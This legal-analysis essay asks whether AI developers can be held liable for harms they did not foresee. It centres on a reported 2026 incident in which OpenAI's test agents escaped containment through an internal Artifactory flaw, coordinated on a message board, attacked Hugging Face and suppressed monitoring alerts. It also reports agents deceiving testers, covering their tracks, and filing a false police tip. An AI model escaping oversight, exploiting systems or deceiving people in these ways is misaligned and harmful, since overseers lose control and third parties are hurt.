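When OpenAI disclosed its role in the attack on July 21, it described an "unprecedented cyber incident". Matthew Tokson, a law professor at the University of Utah, called the law "all a bit unwritten" in eNCA's *When rogue AI launches a cyberattack, who is legally responsible?* because no AI agent had broken out of its test environment and hacked other people before. The article also quotes Ryan Calo, a law professor at the University of Washington, who thought OpenAI could rely on the lack of legal precedent if sued, but that later defendants could not. He said that proving someone could have anticipated such an incident "shouldn't be so hard now that it's begun to happen".

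In a negligence case, the lack of any known earlier attack would help OpenAI more than the lack of an earlier court decision, which would not help much because a jury can find a developer careless without one. The lack of a known attack suggests that even a careful developer might not have expected this one, and it gives a jury little to compare OpenAI's precautions with. Calo made a similar point in Axios' *Making companies liable could rein in runaway AI*. He thinks courts are unlikely to hold AI developers strictly liable if they consider AI socially useful. Claimants would then have to prove negligence, which is harder while the norms of reasonable AI safety are still emerging.

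Later defendants may have more room to claim surprise than Calo suggests. *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (Irreplaceable Education Fund, 2026), filed by four advocacy groups against five AI developers, lists incidents that came to light after the July attack. In one, an agent got into an Australian government healthcare database, an intrusion that closely resembles what happened at Hugging Face. In another, an Anthropic model sent the Philadelphia police a false tip about an unsolved murder. Anthropic could argue that no agent had done that before, and a court would have to decide whether an earlier break-in made false police reports foreseeable or only more break-ins.

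### Why critics think it was predictable

In *The AI That Hacked Its Way Out*, Klonick (2026), a law professor at St. John's University, argued that the attack was an ordinary failure of control. She wrote that OpenAI had disabled its own safeguards and misconfigured its containment, and that the models escaped "because someone left the door open". She distrusts OpenAI's account because it makes a mistake sound like proof of a powerful product, shortly before the company was expected to go public. OpenAI also has a legal reason to call the attack unprecedented, since a company is harder to sue if it could not have foreseen the harm.

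The day before, in *The Hugging Face hack was just a matter of time*, Toner (2026) had agreed with OpenAI that the attack was a first. Toner, who runs a research centre at Georgetown University and used to sit on OpenAI's board, called it the first cyberattack that AI had conceived, designed and carried out. But she also described an "open secret" among AI developers, who had long expected an incident like this. They already knew that agents tend towards "reward hacking", achieving a goal in a way nobody intended, sometimes by cheating. Agents had deleted off-limits data, renamed files to mislead testers and covered their tracks.

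Toner's account would help a claimant prove foreseeability but could make it harder to prove that OpenAI was careless. She writes that the best engineers in the world still don't know how to prevent such incidents, so OpenAI could ask what it should have done differently. Klonick would answer that it should have secured the test properly. But she wrote a month before OpenAI and METR published their detailed reports, which suggest that the test was not simply left unsecured. To escape, the agents had to find and exploit flaws in the software around them.

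A claimant could combine the two accounts and argue that OpenAI knew it could not make its agents reliably obedient, so it should have built stronger barriers around them or watched them more closely. The claimant would need evidence of what OpenAI knew, which would be difficult to prove in court if the problem was an open secret that nobody had written down.

### What developers and researchers had written down

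Many people had written about such harms, in varying detail. In February 2015 Sam Altman, now OpenAI's chief executive, wrote that superhuman machine intelligence was probably the greatest threat to humanity's continued existence. The Irreplaceable Education Fund and its fellow claimants quote this, along with a 2025 Google DeepMind paper that mentions harms that could "permanently destroy humanity". Such statements show that developers took the dangers of AI seriously, but an engineer could not have learned from them how to isolate a test.

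Researchers had also described the specific behaviour. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, a 2016 paper by researchers at Google, OpenAI and two universities, discussed reward hacking at length. In March 2023 OpenAI reported that, during testing, GPT-4 had persuaded a human worker to solve a puzzle meant to keep bots off a website. The model told the worker it was a person with poor eyesight.

The closest warning appeared in September 2024, in OpenAI's safety report on its o1 model. In a hacking exercise much like those of July 2026, the model had to break into a target computer and retrieve a hidden flag, but a fault in the test system kept the target from starting. The model scanned the network and found that a misconfiguration had exposed the software that controlled the test machine. It used that software to start a new copy of the target with an instruction to print the flag. OpenAI considered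 this harmless, but said that the model had responded to an impossible goal by gathering more resources and using them in an unexpected way.

The report described an agent that could not finish a hacking exercise as intended and responded by getting into a system outside the exercise. A reader could have concluded that test environments needed stronger isolation, especially for impossible tasks. The model in that test acted alone and never left OpenAI's own machines, so OpenAI can fairly say that the report did not describe hundreds of agents cooperating to attack a third party.

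By 2025 state legislators were reading about these risks too. *AB 316 (Krell)* (2025), the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's analysis of an AI liability bill, cites the GPT-4 episode and the January 2025 *International AI Safety Report*, which said that agents had some success at carrying out cyberattacks in tests. But the committee's staff also wrote that autonomous systems can behave in ways "that are not foreseeable to developers or deployers", which OpenAI could quote in its defence. The two passages are compatible, because the staff expected agents to do surprising things without knowing what those things would be.

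Anyone who looks for warnings after an accident will probably find some and will tend to overrate them. In a 1995 experiment, Kim Kamin and Jeffrey Rachlinski asked people whether a city should pay for a precaution against flooding. Three-quarters of those who decided in advance thought a flood was too unlikely to justify the precaution. Most of those told that a flood had happened thought the city had been negligent not to take it. Researchers have published many predictions about AI that have not come true, and a jury that sees only the accurate ones will think the attack was more predictable than it was. Toner's account of an open secret should be discounted somewhat for this reason, since she gave it a week after OpenAI's disclosure. Hindsight is a weaker objection to the o1 report, because OpenAI singled out the episode in it as noteworthy almost two years before the attack.

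### The suits over the attack

Hugging Face could have asked a court to decide whether OpenAI should have foreseen the attack, but its chief executive said it would not pursue legal action "at this time". Klonick points out that OpenAI had admitted Hugging Face to a programme that gives it access to the same models for defence, so the two companies had a business relationship to protect.

Other parties have sued instead. On September 29, Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology (LASST), a non-profit law group, filed a complaint in San Francisco Superior Court. *OpenAI lawsuit asks court to stop its AI agents hacking again* (Constantin, 2026) cites a CNBC report that this appeared to be the first public case seeking to hold an AI developer liable for harm caused by its rogue systems. LASST's founder, Tyler Whitmer, said there were "structural reasons" why Hugging Face had not acted.

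LASST is suing under California's Unfair Competition Law, which covers unlawful and unfair business practices. It must show that it was itself injured, and it says its staff "diverted dozens of hours of work" to briefing officials and the public about the attack. It alleges that the unlawful practice was a breach of the state's computer crime statute, which applies to anyone who "knowingly" and without permission accesses a computer or causes someone else to do so.

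"Knowingly" is a harder standard to meet than foreseeability, because a company can fail to expect something it should have expected. According to *OpenAI hit with landmark lawsuit following Hugging Face hack* (Lotz, 2026), LASST alleges that OpenAI's employees or officers caused the break-in "either with actual knowledge or in willful blindness". Wilful blindness means deliberately avoiding confirming what one already suspects. Calo had doubted that a criminal case would succeed because prosecutors would have to show that OpenAI was at least reckless, and LASST may face a similar difficulty in its civil case.

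LASST's best evidence is a timeline, which Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofit Sues OpenAI Over Agents' Hugging Face Breach* (2026) sets out. OpenAI had sealed the agents off from the internet except for an internal copy of Artifactory, a tool for distributing software. LASST alleges that the agents had used a flaw in this tool to reach the internet by May 26, and that they gained administrator control of it on June 26. OpenAI took the compromised installation offline on July 5 and resumed the tests on July 7. The agents quickly built a new message board, and they attacked Hugging Face on July 10 and 11.

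The decision to resume testing is the most damaging part of this account. OpenAI could answer that the leaders who handled the July 5 incident had not understood what another team had seen in May. That would be a reasonable reply to the charge that it acted knowingly, but a poor one in a negligence case, because a jury could easily find that a careful company would have passed those observations on before restarting the tests.

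LASST asks the court to forbid OpenAI from knowingly breaking into computers, whether directly or through its agents. It also seeks legal fees but no damages. OpenAI calls the suit "completely without merit".

California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, had also been investigating OpenAI and served it with a subpoena at about the time LASST sued. On November 16 he filed his own suit in the same court. His *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* claims that OpenAI's practices are a public nuisance (an unreasonable interference with public rights) and that the company broke the Unfair Competition Law, partly by misleading people about its safeguards.

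Bonta calls the attack "entirely foreseeable" because, he says, OpenAI knew the models were dangerous but tested them in a flawed environment without proper oversight. He also alleges that OpenAI has warned about AI-powered cyberattacks for nearly a decade, broke its own internal policies and, in the weeks before the attack, "ignored or missed signs" that its agents had escaped. The difference matters in law because if OpenAI ignored the signs, it knew about the danger, but if it missed them, a court would have to ask whether it should have noticed.

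Bonta also says OpenAI admitted to his office that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. The number is hard to interpret without knowing when the incidents happened, how serious they were and when OpenAI learned of them. Bot Mutiny's *California Sues OpenAI Over Hugging Face Attack* (2026) notes that the Guardian's report of the figure does not identify the incidents, and Bonta accuses OpenAI of refusing to give him the details. If OpenAI knew of even a dozen serious escapes before July, it could hardly claim that another was a surprise. If it found them all afterwards by searching old records, they show that the danger was real but not that OpenAI knew about it in time. A claimant could still argue that OpenAI should have searched sooner.

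*California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (Boone, 2026) reports that Bonta wants OpenAI to pay civil penalties, change its practices, and give up any profits from those he objects to. OpenAI replied that he seems to be singling it out over a challenge that "every major AI lab" has identified, and that since the attack it had published detailed reports and strengthened its safeguards. The first part of that reply might persuade a court that OpenAI was no worse than its competitors. But it is hard to reconcile with the word "unprecedented", because a reasonable developer would know about a danger that every major developer has identified, though much depends on when they identified it.

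Both cases are at an early stage, and the allegations are still unproven. Even a victory for Bonta might not settle whether a reasonable developer would have foreseen the attack. In *People v. ConAgra* (2017), a California appeals court upheld a public-nuisance judgment against companies that had promoted lead paint for use inside homes while knowing it was dangerous. If the court in OpenAI's case also focuses on what the company actually knew, it may never need to decide what the company should have known, which is the question that would matter most to other developers.

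### What AB 316 rules out

LASST relies on AB 316, which became section 1714.46 of the California Civil Code and took effect on January 1, 2026. Under the law, a defendant who "developed, modified, or used" an AI system that allegedly harmed the claimant may not argue that the AI "autonomously caused the harm".

The statute still allows a defendant to raise any other defence, "including evidence relevant to causation or foreseeability", and to present evidence that somebody else was at fault. OpenAI can therefore argue that no reasonable developer would have expected its agents to attack anyone.

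An earlier version of the bill did not include that list. The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *AB 316 (Krell)* (2025) records that the technology group TechNet and the California Chamber of Commerce feared the bill would keep out evidence about causation, foreseeability and the fault of others. The final text protects all three. A claimant might cite an earlier committee analysis that described the bill as an attempt to stop defendants from arguing that an AI system "acted unforeseeably", but a court would probably give more weight to the enacted text.

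The list is slightly odd, because a claimant in a negligence case has to prove foreseeability, which is not normally a defence. AB 316 does not appear to shift that burden, and the Senate committee's staff wrote that claimants would still have to establish every element of their claims.

The Senate committee's staff found no defendant who had won with the argument that AB 316 does prohibit. Their one example of an attempt came from Canada, where Air Canada's chatbot had wrongly promised a passenger a bereavement discount. The airline argued that the chatbot was "a separate legal entity" responsible for its own actions. A tribunal rejected this and made the airline pay about 812 Canadian dollars.

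AB 316 may matter more in disputes about causation. If someone leaves a car unlocked and a thief steals it and runs over a pedestrian, a court may decide that the thief's choice, not the owner's carelessness, was the legal cause of the injury. A developer could try to argue that its agent's choice was likewise the legal cause of a harm. AB 316 seems to bar that argument, although the developer can still argue that better precautions would have made no difference.

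According to Axios, a man in Australia wanted a place in a fitness class that was already full, and the AI agent he sent to get one allegedly broke into the booking software and took somebody else's place. Suppose this happened in California and the person who lost her place sued both the man and the developer. Neither could blame the agent, but they could still dispute whether the harm was foreseeable. The man could say he had no reason to expect that a request for a fitness class would lead to hacking, and that the developer should have prevented it. The developer could also say it didn't expect the hacking, but few juries would believe that after July 2026.

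AB 316 stops OpenAI from blaming the agents, but LASST must still show that OpenAI acted knowingly. LASST points out that some agents wrote in their reasoning that the attack was "out of scope and unethical". If a court treated an agent's reasoning as the company's knowledge, LASST would have an easy case. But the Assembly committee's staff defended AB 316 by arguing that AI systems are tools, not responsible actors, and it is hard to see how a tool's reasoning could count as its owner's knowledge. LASST's case looks stronger if it can show that a human employee knew about the danger or chose not to look.

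### What should count as notice

Developers can still argue that a harm was unforeseeable, so courts will have to decide which documents and events they should have treated as warnings. A sensible test is whether a careful reader could have worked out what to do differently. A reader could not have done so from Altman's remark about the survival of humanity. A reader of the o1 report could have identified a broad precaution, such as a stronger barrier around hacking tests, but not a narrow one, such as software that looks for agents leaving one another messages.

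OpenAI's own observations from May onwards made both harms foreseeable. It had already observed a message board in May, and by July 7 it could have kept the tests offline until it understood how someone had taken over Artifactory. These facts were scattered among several teams, but that makes little difference to a negligence claim because the law generally treats a company as knowing what its employees learn in the course of their work.

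Treating every strange log entry as notice would be unfair. Lotz mentions reports of tens of thousands of possible examples of problematic behaviour by agents, most of which may prove trivial. A developer that investigates a sample of such entries and finds nothing serious has behaved reasonably, even if an entry it didn't check later proves important. The case for notice is much stronger when the same behaviour recurs or gets worse, as allegedly happened when OpenAI's agents went from reaching the internet to seizing control of a server.

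Developers can foresee more from a detailed account of an accident than from news that one has happened. Other developers learned from OpenAI's July 21 disclosure that the danger was real. They also learned, from the reports that OpenAI and METR published on August 26, how agents could turn a shared software tool into a message board and then into a way out. A developer that leaves the same kind of tool open to its agents in 2027 will struggle to argue that the result was unforeseeable.

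### Whether developers will stop writing things down

The best evidence against OpenAI comes largely from the company itself. Bot Mutiny reports that much of LASST's account of the attack draws on OpenAI's technical report and on METR's investigation, which OpenAI had allowed. Bonta cites an October disclosure that agents working inside OpenAI could suppress monitoring alerts. A cautious lawyer might conclude from this that OpenAI should have investigated less and published nothing.

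Publishing a warning about a danger does not make a company's legal position much worse than its competitors'. In negligence, a court asks what a reasonable developer would have known, so OpenAI's o1 report put Meta and Anthropic on notice as much as OpenAI. Bonta's deception claim concerns OpenAI's promises about safeguards rather than its warnings. To avoid such a claim, a company would have to stop reassuring people or make its reassurances true.

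Internal records are a more serious problem, since a competitor that never wrote down what its agents did would have fewer embarrassing documents to hand over. Developers have other reasons to keep records. Engineers cannot fix a model without describing what went wrong, and companies that sell shares to the public must disclose serious risks. In an amended filing on November 10, Anthropic warned that a catastrophe involving AI might be too large for the insurance industry to cover, and the Irreplaceable Education Fund and its fellow claimants quoted the warning in their complaint two days later. But a company can satisfy investors with general warnings, and engineers can discuss a bug aloud. The records most likely to go unwritten are the specific ones that would help a claimant, such as a memo predicting that agents would escape through a particular tool.

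American law already protects some safety work from being used in this way. Courts generally do not let a claimant prove carelessness by showing that the defendant made repairs after an accident, because otherwise companies might put off repairs. Congress also barred the use of the National Transportation Safety Board's accident reports in damages suits, though claimants can still use its investigators' factual findings. A similar rule for AI could keep a developer's analysis of an incident out of court while leaving the logs available. This would make developers more willing to study their failures. The rule should not extend to warnings written before the harm, because without the memo that predicted the escape, a claimant might be unable to show that anyone had foreseen it.

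## Whether the first defendant has usually escaped liability

The first victim of a harm may lose in court even when the harm was foreseeable. Judge Willett complained that officials escape liability as long as they are the first to behave badly. If courts treated every new kind of harm that way, there would be a very strong case for changing the rules before AI agents cause more new kinds of harm. Past cases support Willett's complaint about officials, though not as fully as he states it. Companies have had less success arguing that a harm was new, but some of their victims waited decades before anyone won a case.

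### How often immunity ends a claim

*How Qualified Immunity Fails* (Schwartz, 2017) examined the court files of 1,183 lawsuits that civilians brought against state and local police in 2011 and 2012. The suits came from five federal districts, in Texas, Florida, Ohio, Pennsylvania and California. Defendants could have claimed qualified immunity in 979 of them. Courts dismissed only 38 of those cases, or 3.9%, on that ground.

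Defendants claimed the immunity in only 37.6% of the cases where it was available, or about 368, and it ended roughly one in ten of those cases. In many of the others, the two sides disagreed about what had happened, which a judge usually cannot resolve without a trial. Sometimes a judge dismissed one claim and the rest of the lawsuit continued.

These figures show that immunity ends few police cases, but they don't show how often it defeats new kinds of claim. If 50 of every 1,000 cases concerned conduct that no court had considered, and immunity ended 38 of those 50 and no others, it would end 76% of the cases about new conduct but only 3.8% of all cases. Schwartz did not count new kinds of claim separately, so her result is compatible with Willett's complaint.

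Officials do much better on appeal. In *Unaccountable*, Tiezzi, McNamara and Pohl (2024) used software to classify 5,526 federal appeals from 2010 to 2020 in which someone raised qualified immunity. The courts granted it in 54% of these appeals and denied it in 26%. In the rest, they gave a mixed ruling or did not decide the point. The study's publisher, the Institute for Justice, represents people who sue officials and wants to abolish the doctrine. But the software seems reliable, since it correctly identified the winner in 96.3% of a hand-coded test sample.

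The two studies are consistent. The second includes a case only if an official claimed immunity and one side appealed the ruling, whereas Schwartz also counted suits that settled or failed for other reasons. The 54% figure overstates how many people lost for lack of a precedent, because courts also grant immunity when the official did nothing unconstitutional. In roughly a quarter of the grants, the coders could not clearly tell which reason the court had relied on.

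One comparison in the study bears on novelty. Officials who appealed after losing in the trial court won outright in 23% of excessive-force cases, but in 34% of cases about free speech and other First Amendment rights. Tiezzi and colleagues suggest that First Amendment cases differ more from one another, so claimants have more trouble finding a matching precedent, but they accept that their data cannot prove this.

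One example is Anthony Novak, who made a Facebook page that parodied the police department in Parma, Ohio. Officers arrested him nearly a month after he took it down. He spent four days in jail, and a jury later acquitted him. When he sued, the federal appeals court granted the officers immunity because he had no precedent establishing that the Constitution protects "deleting comments or copying the official warning", which he had done to keep up the joke. The case looked new largely because the court described his conduct in so much detail.

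A first claimant who loses may still help later claimants if the court rules that the conduct was unconstitutional. The Supreme Court used to require courts to decide that question, but they can now choose whether to. *The New Qualified Immunity* (Nielson and Walker, 2015) analysed more than 800 decisions to see how often they still do. According to a review on the legal website Jotwell, courts left the question undecided in about a quarter of cases, up from less than 6% under the old rule.

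Courts thus still answer the constitutional question most of the time, although Nielson and Walker suspect they avoid certain types of question, which could well include new ones. The answers tend to favour officials. When the Ninth Circuit decided the question, it found a violation in 16.4% of cases, but the Fifth Circuit did so in only 1.3%. The Fifth Circuit decides the question more often, so it develops the law faster, but it seldom produces a precedent that a future victim could use. Most appeals courts also treat only their published opinions as binding, and in the Institute for Justice's data, appeals courts published just 35% of their immunity rulings.

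### The people who lost while the law on Tasers was developing

Police had been using Tasers for years before the Ninth Circuit ruled on how serious a use of force it is to fire one at someone. In July 2005 an officer in Coronado, California, stopped Carl Bryan for not wearing a seatbelt. Bryan got out of his car and behaved strangely, but he was unarmed, made no threats and stood at least twenty feet away. The officer shot him with a Taser dart. Bryan fell on his face, damaging his teeth, and needed surgery to remove the dart.

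Three judges first ruled in December 2009 that the officer had violated Bryan's clearly established rights, according to the summary in FindLaw's *Bryan v. McPherson* (2009). The officer then asked them to reconsider because two other Taser cases were pending, and associations of California cities and counties supported him. In the Ninth Circuit's *Bryan v. MacPherson* (2010), the same judges still thought the force was excessive but granted him immunity, partly because there were so few earlier rulings. The judges had changed their minds about how clear the law was in 2005, so it is hard to believe that the officer could have known at the time what it required.

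The Ninth Circuit decided the other two cases together in *Mattos v. Agarano* (2011). Malaika Brooks was seven months pregnant and driving her son to school in Seattle when police stopped her for speeding. She refused to sign the ticket or get out of the car, and an officer used a Taser on her three times in less than a minute. Jayzel Mattos had asked her daughter to call the police during an argument with her husband. An officer moving in to arrest her husband pressed against her, and she put out an arm to protect herself. The officer fired his Taser at her without warning.

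The judges held that both women had described unconstitutional force but that the officers were immune. They could have ruled on immunity alone, but they wrote that police and lower courts badly needed guidance on when such force is unconstitutional. That same month, the Fairfield Police Department in California circulated a training bulletin about the two cases, *Use of Taser Can Be Ruled Unconstitutional* (2011). Bryan, Brooks and Mattos got no damages for the constitutional violations, but their cases probably spared some other people the same treatment.

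Donald Blondin did better, although police used a Taser on him in 2008, before any of these rulings. He had heard noise and come outside to investigate. He saw officers holding his neighbour on the ground and asked what they were doing. He was thirty-seven feet away and, according to a witness, frozen with fear when a sergeant fired the Taser. In *Gravelet-Blondin v. Shelton*, the Ninth Circuit refused to grant immunity, writing that officers do not become immune "every time a novel method is used to inflict injury". It relied on older cases about beanbag rounds and pepper spray, which had already established that police may not use significant force on someone who is merely passive.

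That principle would help the first victim of any new technology, but Bryan's case shows that courts do not apply it consistently. The court distinguished the two men because Bryan had ignored orders to stay in his car. A more generous court could have decided that the older cases covered Bryan too.

The law remained unclear in some cases after 2011. In the Ninth Circuit's *Turner v. Johnigan* (2022), an officer in Los Angeles used her Taser eleven times in about two minutes on Daniel Turner, a suspect in an attempted robbery. By the end, he was lying face down under several officers and gripping a metal grate. The court granted immunity because *Mattos* concerned people suspected of minor offences who had barely resisted. One judge wrote separately to explain how the law had developed since Turner's arrest, noting that most immunity cases end in short rulings like this one, which give trial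 courts little guidance. Willett's complaint therefore understates the problem in one way, because officials can escape liability even when they are not the first.

But plaintiffs who lost on immunity did not always lose the whole case. Brooks could still sue the officers for assault and battery under Washington law, and Turner's battery claim under California law also survived the appeal. Suing the city is less promising. *Municipal Immunity* (Schwartz 2023), which draws on almost 1,200 police cases from five districts, found that claims against local governments were far harder to prove.

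### A vaccine and an insulation material

Companies cannot rely on qualified immunity, so past court rulings on products that caused new kinds of injury are a better guide to what may happen to AI developers.

In April 1955, days after the US government licensed Jonas Salk's polio vaccine, children who had received doses from Cutter Laboratories began to develop polio. Some of Cutter's batches contained live virus that the manufacturing process should have killed. Those batches paralysed nearly 200 people, including some whom the children infected, and killed ten.

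The families of two of the children sued. In *Gottsdanker v. Cutter Laboratories*, a California jury decided in 1958 that Cutter had not been negligent. If negligence had been the children's only claim, they would have recovered nothing. But they also claimed breach of warranty, relying on a seller's implied promise that its product is fit to use. A seller can break that promise without being careless. The vaccine had caused the disease it was meant to prevent, so the jury found for the children on the warranty claim.

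On appeal, Cutter mainly argued that the children could not rely on a warranty because they had not bought the vaccine from it, and courts normally let only the buyer do so. California already made an exception for food, and in 1960 the appeals court extended it to vaccines. The first defendant therefore had to pay, although the jury thought it had been careful and no Californian court had applied the rule to a vaccine before. The children won because a form of strict liability was available and the judges were willing to apply it beyond food.

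Asbestos victims waited much longer. In 1924 a British doctor published the case of Nellie Kershaw, a textile worker whose lungs were scarred by asbestos dust. Her employer had refused to compensate her. In the United States, workers who fell ill could usually claim only limited compensation from their employers, and few sued the manufacturers. Johns-Manville, the largest manufacturer, settled eleven claims in 1933 and got the workers' lawyer to promise not to bring any more.

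Clarence Borel installed insulation in Texas from 1936 until 1969, when doctors told him he had asbestosis. He sued the manufacturers that year and died before the trial. His lawyer had recently lost a similar case for another insulation worker, Claude Tomplait. The jury in Borel's case found for the plaintiff, and the Fifth Circuit upheld the verdict in *Borel v. Fibreboard* (1973).

The manufacturers argued that they could not have known of the danger to insulation workers until researchers published a large study in the 1960s. The court replied that a manufacturer must have the knowledge of an expert in its field, keep up with scientific discoveries and test its products. Doctors had been writing about asbestosis since the 1920s, so the jury could reasonably conclude that the manufacturers should have foreseen the danger. In *Beshada*, a court later went further and held other asbestos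 companies liable even if nobody could have known of the danger.

Borel's widow won the first major victory of this kind almost fifty years after the report on Kershaw. The defence of ignorance failed when a court examined it, but by then thousands of people had fallen ill with no prospect of a successful claim. The disease takes decades to develop, which made its cause hard to prove. Strict product liability also became widely available in the United States only in the 1960s. Borel needed it because the jury found he had also been careless, which defeated his negligence claim under Texas law at the time.

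The two cases show that a court can hold a company liable for a new kind of harm without a change in legislation. They also suggest that strict liability matters most when a jury believes the company was careful, as in Cutter's case, or when the victim was partly to blame. But the cases are famous partly because the claimants won, so they cannot show how often first claimants win.

### The first AI cases

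The early AI cases concern chatbots, driver assistance and search summaries. None involves an agent that attacked a stranger's computers, but the defendants have made some of the arguments an agent developer would make.

Megan Garcia sued Character Technologies in 2024, after her fourteen-year-old son killed himself following long conversations with one of its chatbots. According to Rinkerman (2026), in *New Trends in Potential Liabilities of Generative AI Developers and Providers*, the company argued that the constitutional right to free speech protected the chatbot's output, that product liability law does not cover a service or ideas, and that it had owed no recognised legal duty. It relied on these arguments more than on any claim that the harm was unexpected. The last two amount to saying that existing law did not cover this kind of harm.

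In May 2025 Judge Anne Conway allowed most of Garcia's claims to continue. Courts do not usually treat ideas as products, and one had refused to do so when a mother blamed the video game Mortal Kombat for her son's death. But a Florida court had treated the Lyft app as a product in a case about a road accident. Conway took the same approach, so Garcia could sue over defects in the chatbot app's design but not over the ideas the chatbot expressed. Conway also let Garcia pursue Google as a component supplier. Garcia alleged that Google's own researchers had identified dangers in the underlying model. Evidence of that kind makes it hard for a defendant to claim that the harm was a surprise.

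The novelty of chatbots therefore did not defeat Garcia's claim at the start. Conway had to assume at that stage that Garcia's allegations were true, so her ruling does not establish that the app was defective or that it caused the death. Nobody knows whether novelty would have defeated the claim later, because the parties announced a settlement in January 2026. They disclosed little about its terms.

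Foreseeability is more directly in dispute in *Raine v. OpenAI*. Adam Raine was sixteen when he killed himself in April 2025. His parents blame ChatGPT, and that August they sued OpenAI in San Francisco for negligence and for selling a defective product. In its answer in November 2025, OpenAI denied responsibility and blamed, among other things, Adam's "unforeseeable use" of the chatbot. His parents allege that OpenAI's software had flagged 377 of his messages for self-harm. If that is true, a jury would probably find it hard to accept that his use was unforeseeable. Garcia's lawsuit had also drawn wide attention to the danger six months before Adam died.

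The case had not reached trial by the end of 2025, and other claimants had followed. Rinkerman counts seven suits filed in California during 2025 that blame OpenAI for users' suicides. In May 2026 Vandana Joshi, the representative of a man who died in the shooting at Florida State University, sued OpenAI, alleging that the gunman planned the attack with ChatGPT's help. She claims that OpenAI foresaw the risks and should have had a way to alert a human when a user described a specific plan to hurt people.

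*Benavides v. Tesla* reached a verdict. In 2019 a driver in Key Largo, Florida, was using Tesla's Autopilot, which steers and controls speed but requires the driver to pay attention. He dropped his phone and reached for it. The car drove through a junction and hit a parked vehicle. Naibel Benavides Leon and her boyfriend were standing beside it, and the crash killed her and badly injured him. In August 2025 a federal jury found Tesla one-third responsible and ordered it to pay about $243 million, including $200 million in punitive damages. Tesla said it would appeal.

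Tesla blamed the driver and said that no car made in 2019 or since would have prevented the crash. The jury was not persuaded by this argument, which resembles a state-of-the-art defence. The danger was already known, since federal investigators had recommended after a fatal crash in 2016 that carmakers prevent drivers from using such systems on roads they were not designed for. But Tesla had won the first two Autopilot cases to reach a jury, both in California in 2023. Those juries could find for Tesla by blaming the driver, without deciding that the danger was unforeseeable. The record on Autopilot therefore fits the claim that first defendants escape liability, but novelty may have had little to do with those two verdicts.

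A German court ruled in 2026 that Google was liable for errors introduced by its AI Overviews, the summaries above its search results, even though it used new technology to write them. The security expert Bruce Schneier and the data scientist Nathan Sanders defend the result in a passage that Willison quotes. They argue that a business that hired people to write summaries would be liable for their mistakes, and they see no reason to treat it better because it uses AI. Their comparison works well for false statements, which courts have long experience of judging, but it would be less useful for an injury that no human employee could have caused.

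Novelty has so far been a weak defence for AI companies in these cases. But several of the cases involved a death or serious physical injury, which gave the claimants an advantage that many victims of AI agents will lack. The cases are little guide to how a court would treat a business that spent a lot of money investigating an intrusion but suffered no physical damage.

### Victims who never reach a court

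All this evidence comes from people who sued, and they may differ from those who did not. Schwartz warns that the threat of an immunity defence may stop people from suing or persuade them to settle for less. Her earlier results left open the possibility that immunity has most of its effect before a case begins, so she returned to the question in *Qualified Immunity's Selection Effects* (Schwartz, 2020). If lawyers turn away victims who have no precedent to cite, immunity will defeat few lawsuits because the ones it would have defeated are never filed.

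Something similar could happen with AI. A lawyer whose fee depends on winning will hesitate to take a case that needs expensive experts and has no precedent. Even Hugging Face, which had strong evidence and could presumably afford lawyers, chose not to sue.

Settlements make it harder to tell from court judgments whether the first defendant escaped liability. A defendant that settles quietly has still paid, but no judgment records it. Tesla, for example, settled with the family of Walter Huang, an engineer who died in a 2018 Autopilot crash, just before their trial was due to start in 2024. A settlement can also leave later victims without a precedent or the evidence that a trial would have produced. The workers who settled with Johns-Manville in 1933 received some money, but their lawyer promised not to bring more cases against the company, which made it harder for other workers to sue.

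The largest gap may be harm that nobody traces to its cause. Insulation workers knew they were ill, but many did not know that asbestos was responsible. If an AI agent wrongly rejects someone for a loan, that person may never learn that an agent made the decision, let alone that it made a mistake. An organisation cannot sue over a break-in it has not noticed, and at least two of the organisations that Anthropic's models broke into were unaware of it.

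## Whether liability for unknown risks makes developers more careful

Anthropic found its models' break-ins only because it went back through old test records after OpenAI's disclosure. Supporters of strict liability hope that developers would do such searches sooner and more often if they had to pay for harm they had not known about. Critics reply that developers cannot guard against a danger they are unaware of, so the prospect of paying for an accident would not change what they did beforehand.

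*Causation and Forseeability*, an encyclopedia chapter by the law professor Omri Ben-Shahar, traces the critics' argument to Guido Calabresi, who wrote in 1975 that it makes no sense to threaten people with liability for an injury they think cannot happen. In 1980 Shavell extended the argument to injuries that people consider possible but greatly underestimate. Lawsuits are expensive, and they may not be worth the cost if the threat of them hardly affects anyone's behaviour.

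But people can expect surprises from an activity without knowing what they will be. Someone who hands a loaded gun to a child can't list everything that might go wrong, yet liability still gives them a reason not to do it. Similarly, a developer that expects its agents to surprise it could release fewer of them or give them less access to outside systems. Ben-Shahar adds that what people know about a danger depends partly on how hard they look, and that they look harder if they are liable for the harms they miss. He would therefore excuse only risks that were too costly to anticipate.

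### A developer decides whether to test

Suppose a developer thinks there is a 20% chance that its new agent has a hidden flaw. If the flaw exists, it has a 10% chance of costing other people $100 million.

Expected loss without testing = 0.20 × 0.10 × $100 million = $2 million

A test that costs $1 million would always find the failure, and a further $0.5 million would fix it completely.

Expected cost of testing = $1 million + 0.20 × $0.5 million = $1.1 million

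Testing is worthwhile because it costs $0.9 million less than the loss it prevents. Assuming the developer has enough money to cover that loss, whether it tests depends on who would bear the loss.

| Liability rule | Developer's expected cost if it does not test | Developer's expected cost if it tests | Does it test? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ignorance is an excuse | $0 | $1.1 million | No |
| Negligence with a duty to investigate | $2 million | $1.1 million | Yes |
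| Strict liability | $2 million | $1.1 million | Yes |

If ignorance is an excuse, the developer pays only for failures it knew about, so it saves $1.1 million by not testing. Under negligence with a duty to investigate, a court would find the developer careless for skipping a test that costs less than the harm it prevents. Under strict liability, the developer pays for the harm in any case, so it tests because testing costs less than the harm.

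Negligence and strict liability lead to the same result only if the court can judge how much testing was reasonable. Suppose the developer's experts persuade the court that the chance of a failure was only 5%. The expected loss would then have been $0.5 million, less than the cost of the test, so the court would excuse the developer. A developer that expects to win this argument won't test under negligence, but it still would under strict liability, because it believes the chance is 20% and its liability wouldn't depend on the court's estimate.

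A court can also require too much care. Suppose the test costs $1.5 million and finds the failure only half the time. Testing and fixing would cost $1.55 million on average and leave an expected loss of $1 million, for a total of $2.55 million. Doing nothing has an expected loss of only $2 million, so a strictly liable developer would skip the test. But a jury that has heard about a $100 million accident might consider skipping the test careless. A developer that feared such a verdict would spend the $1.55 million, because it would avoid liability for the remaining $1 million if the jury found it careful.

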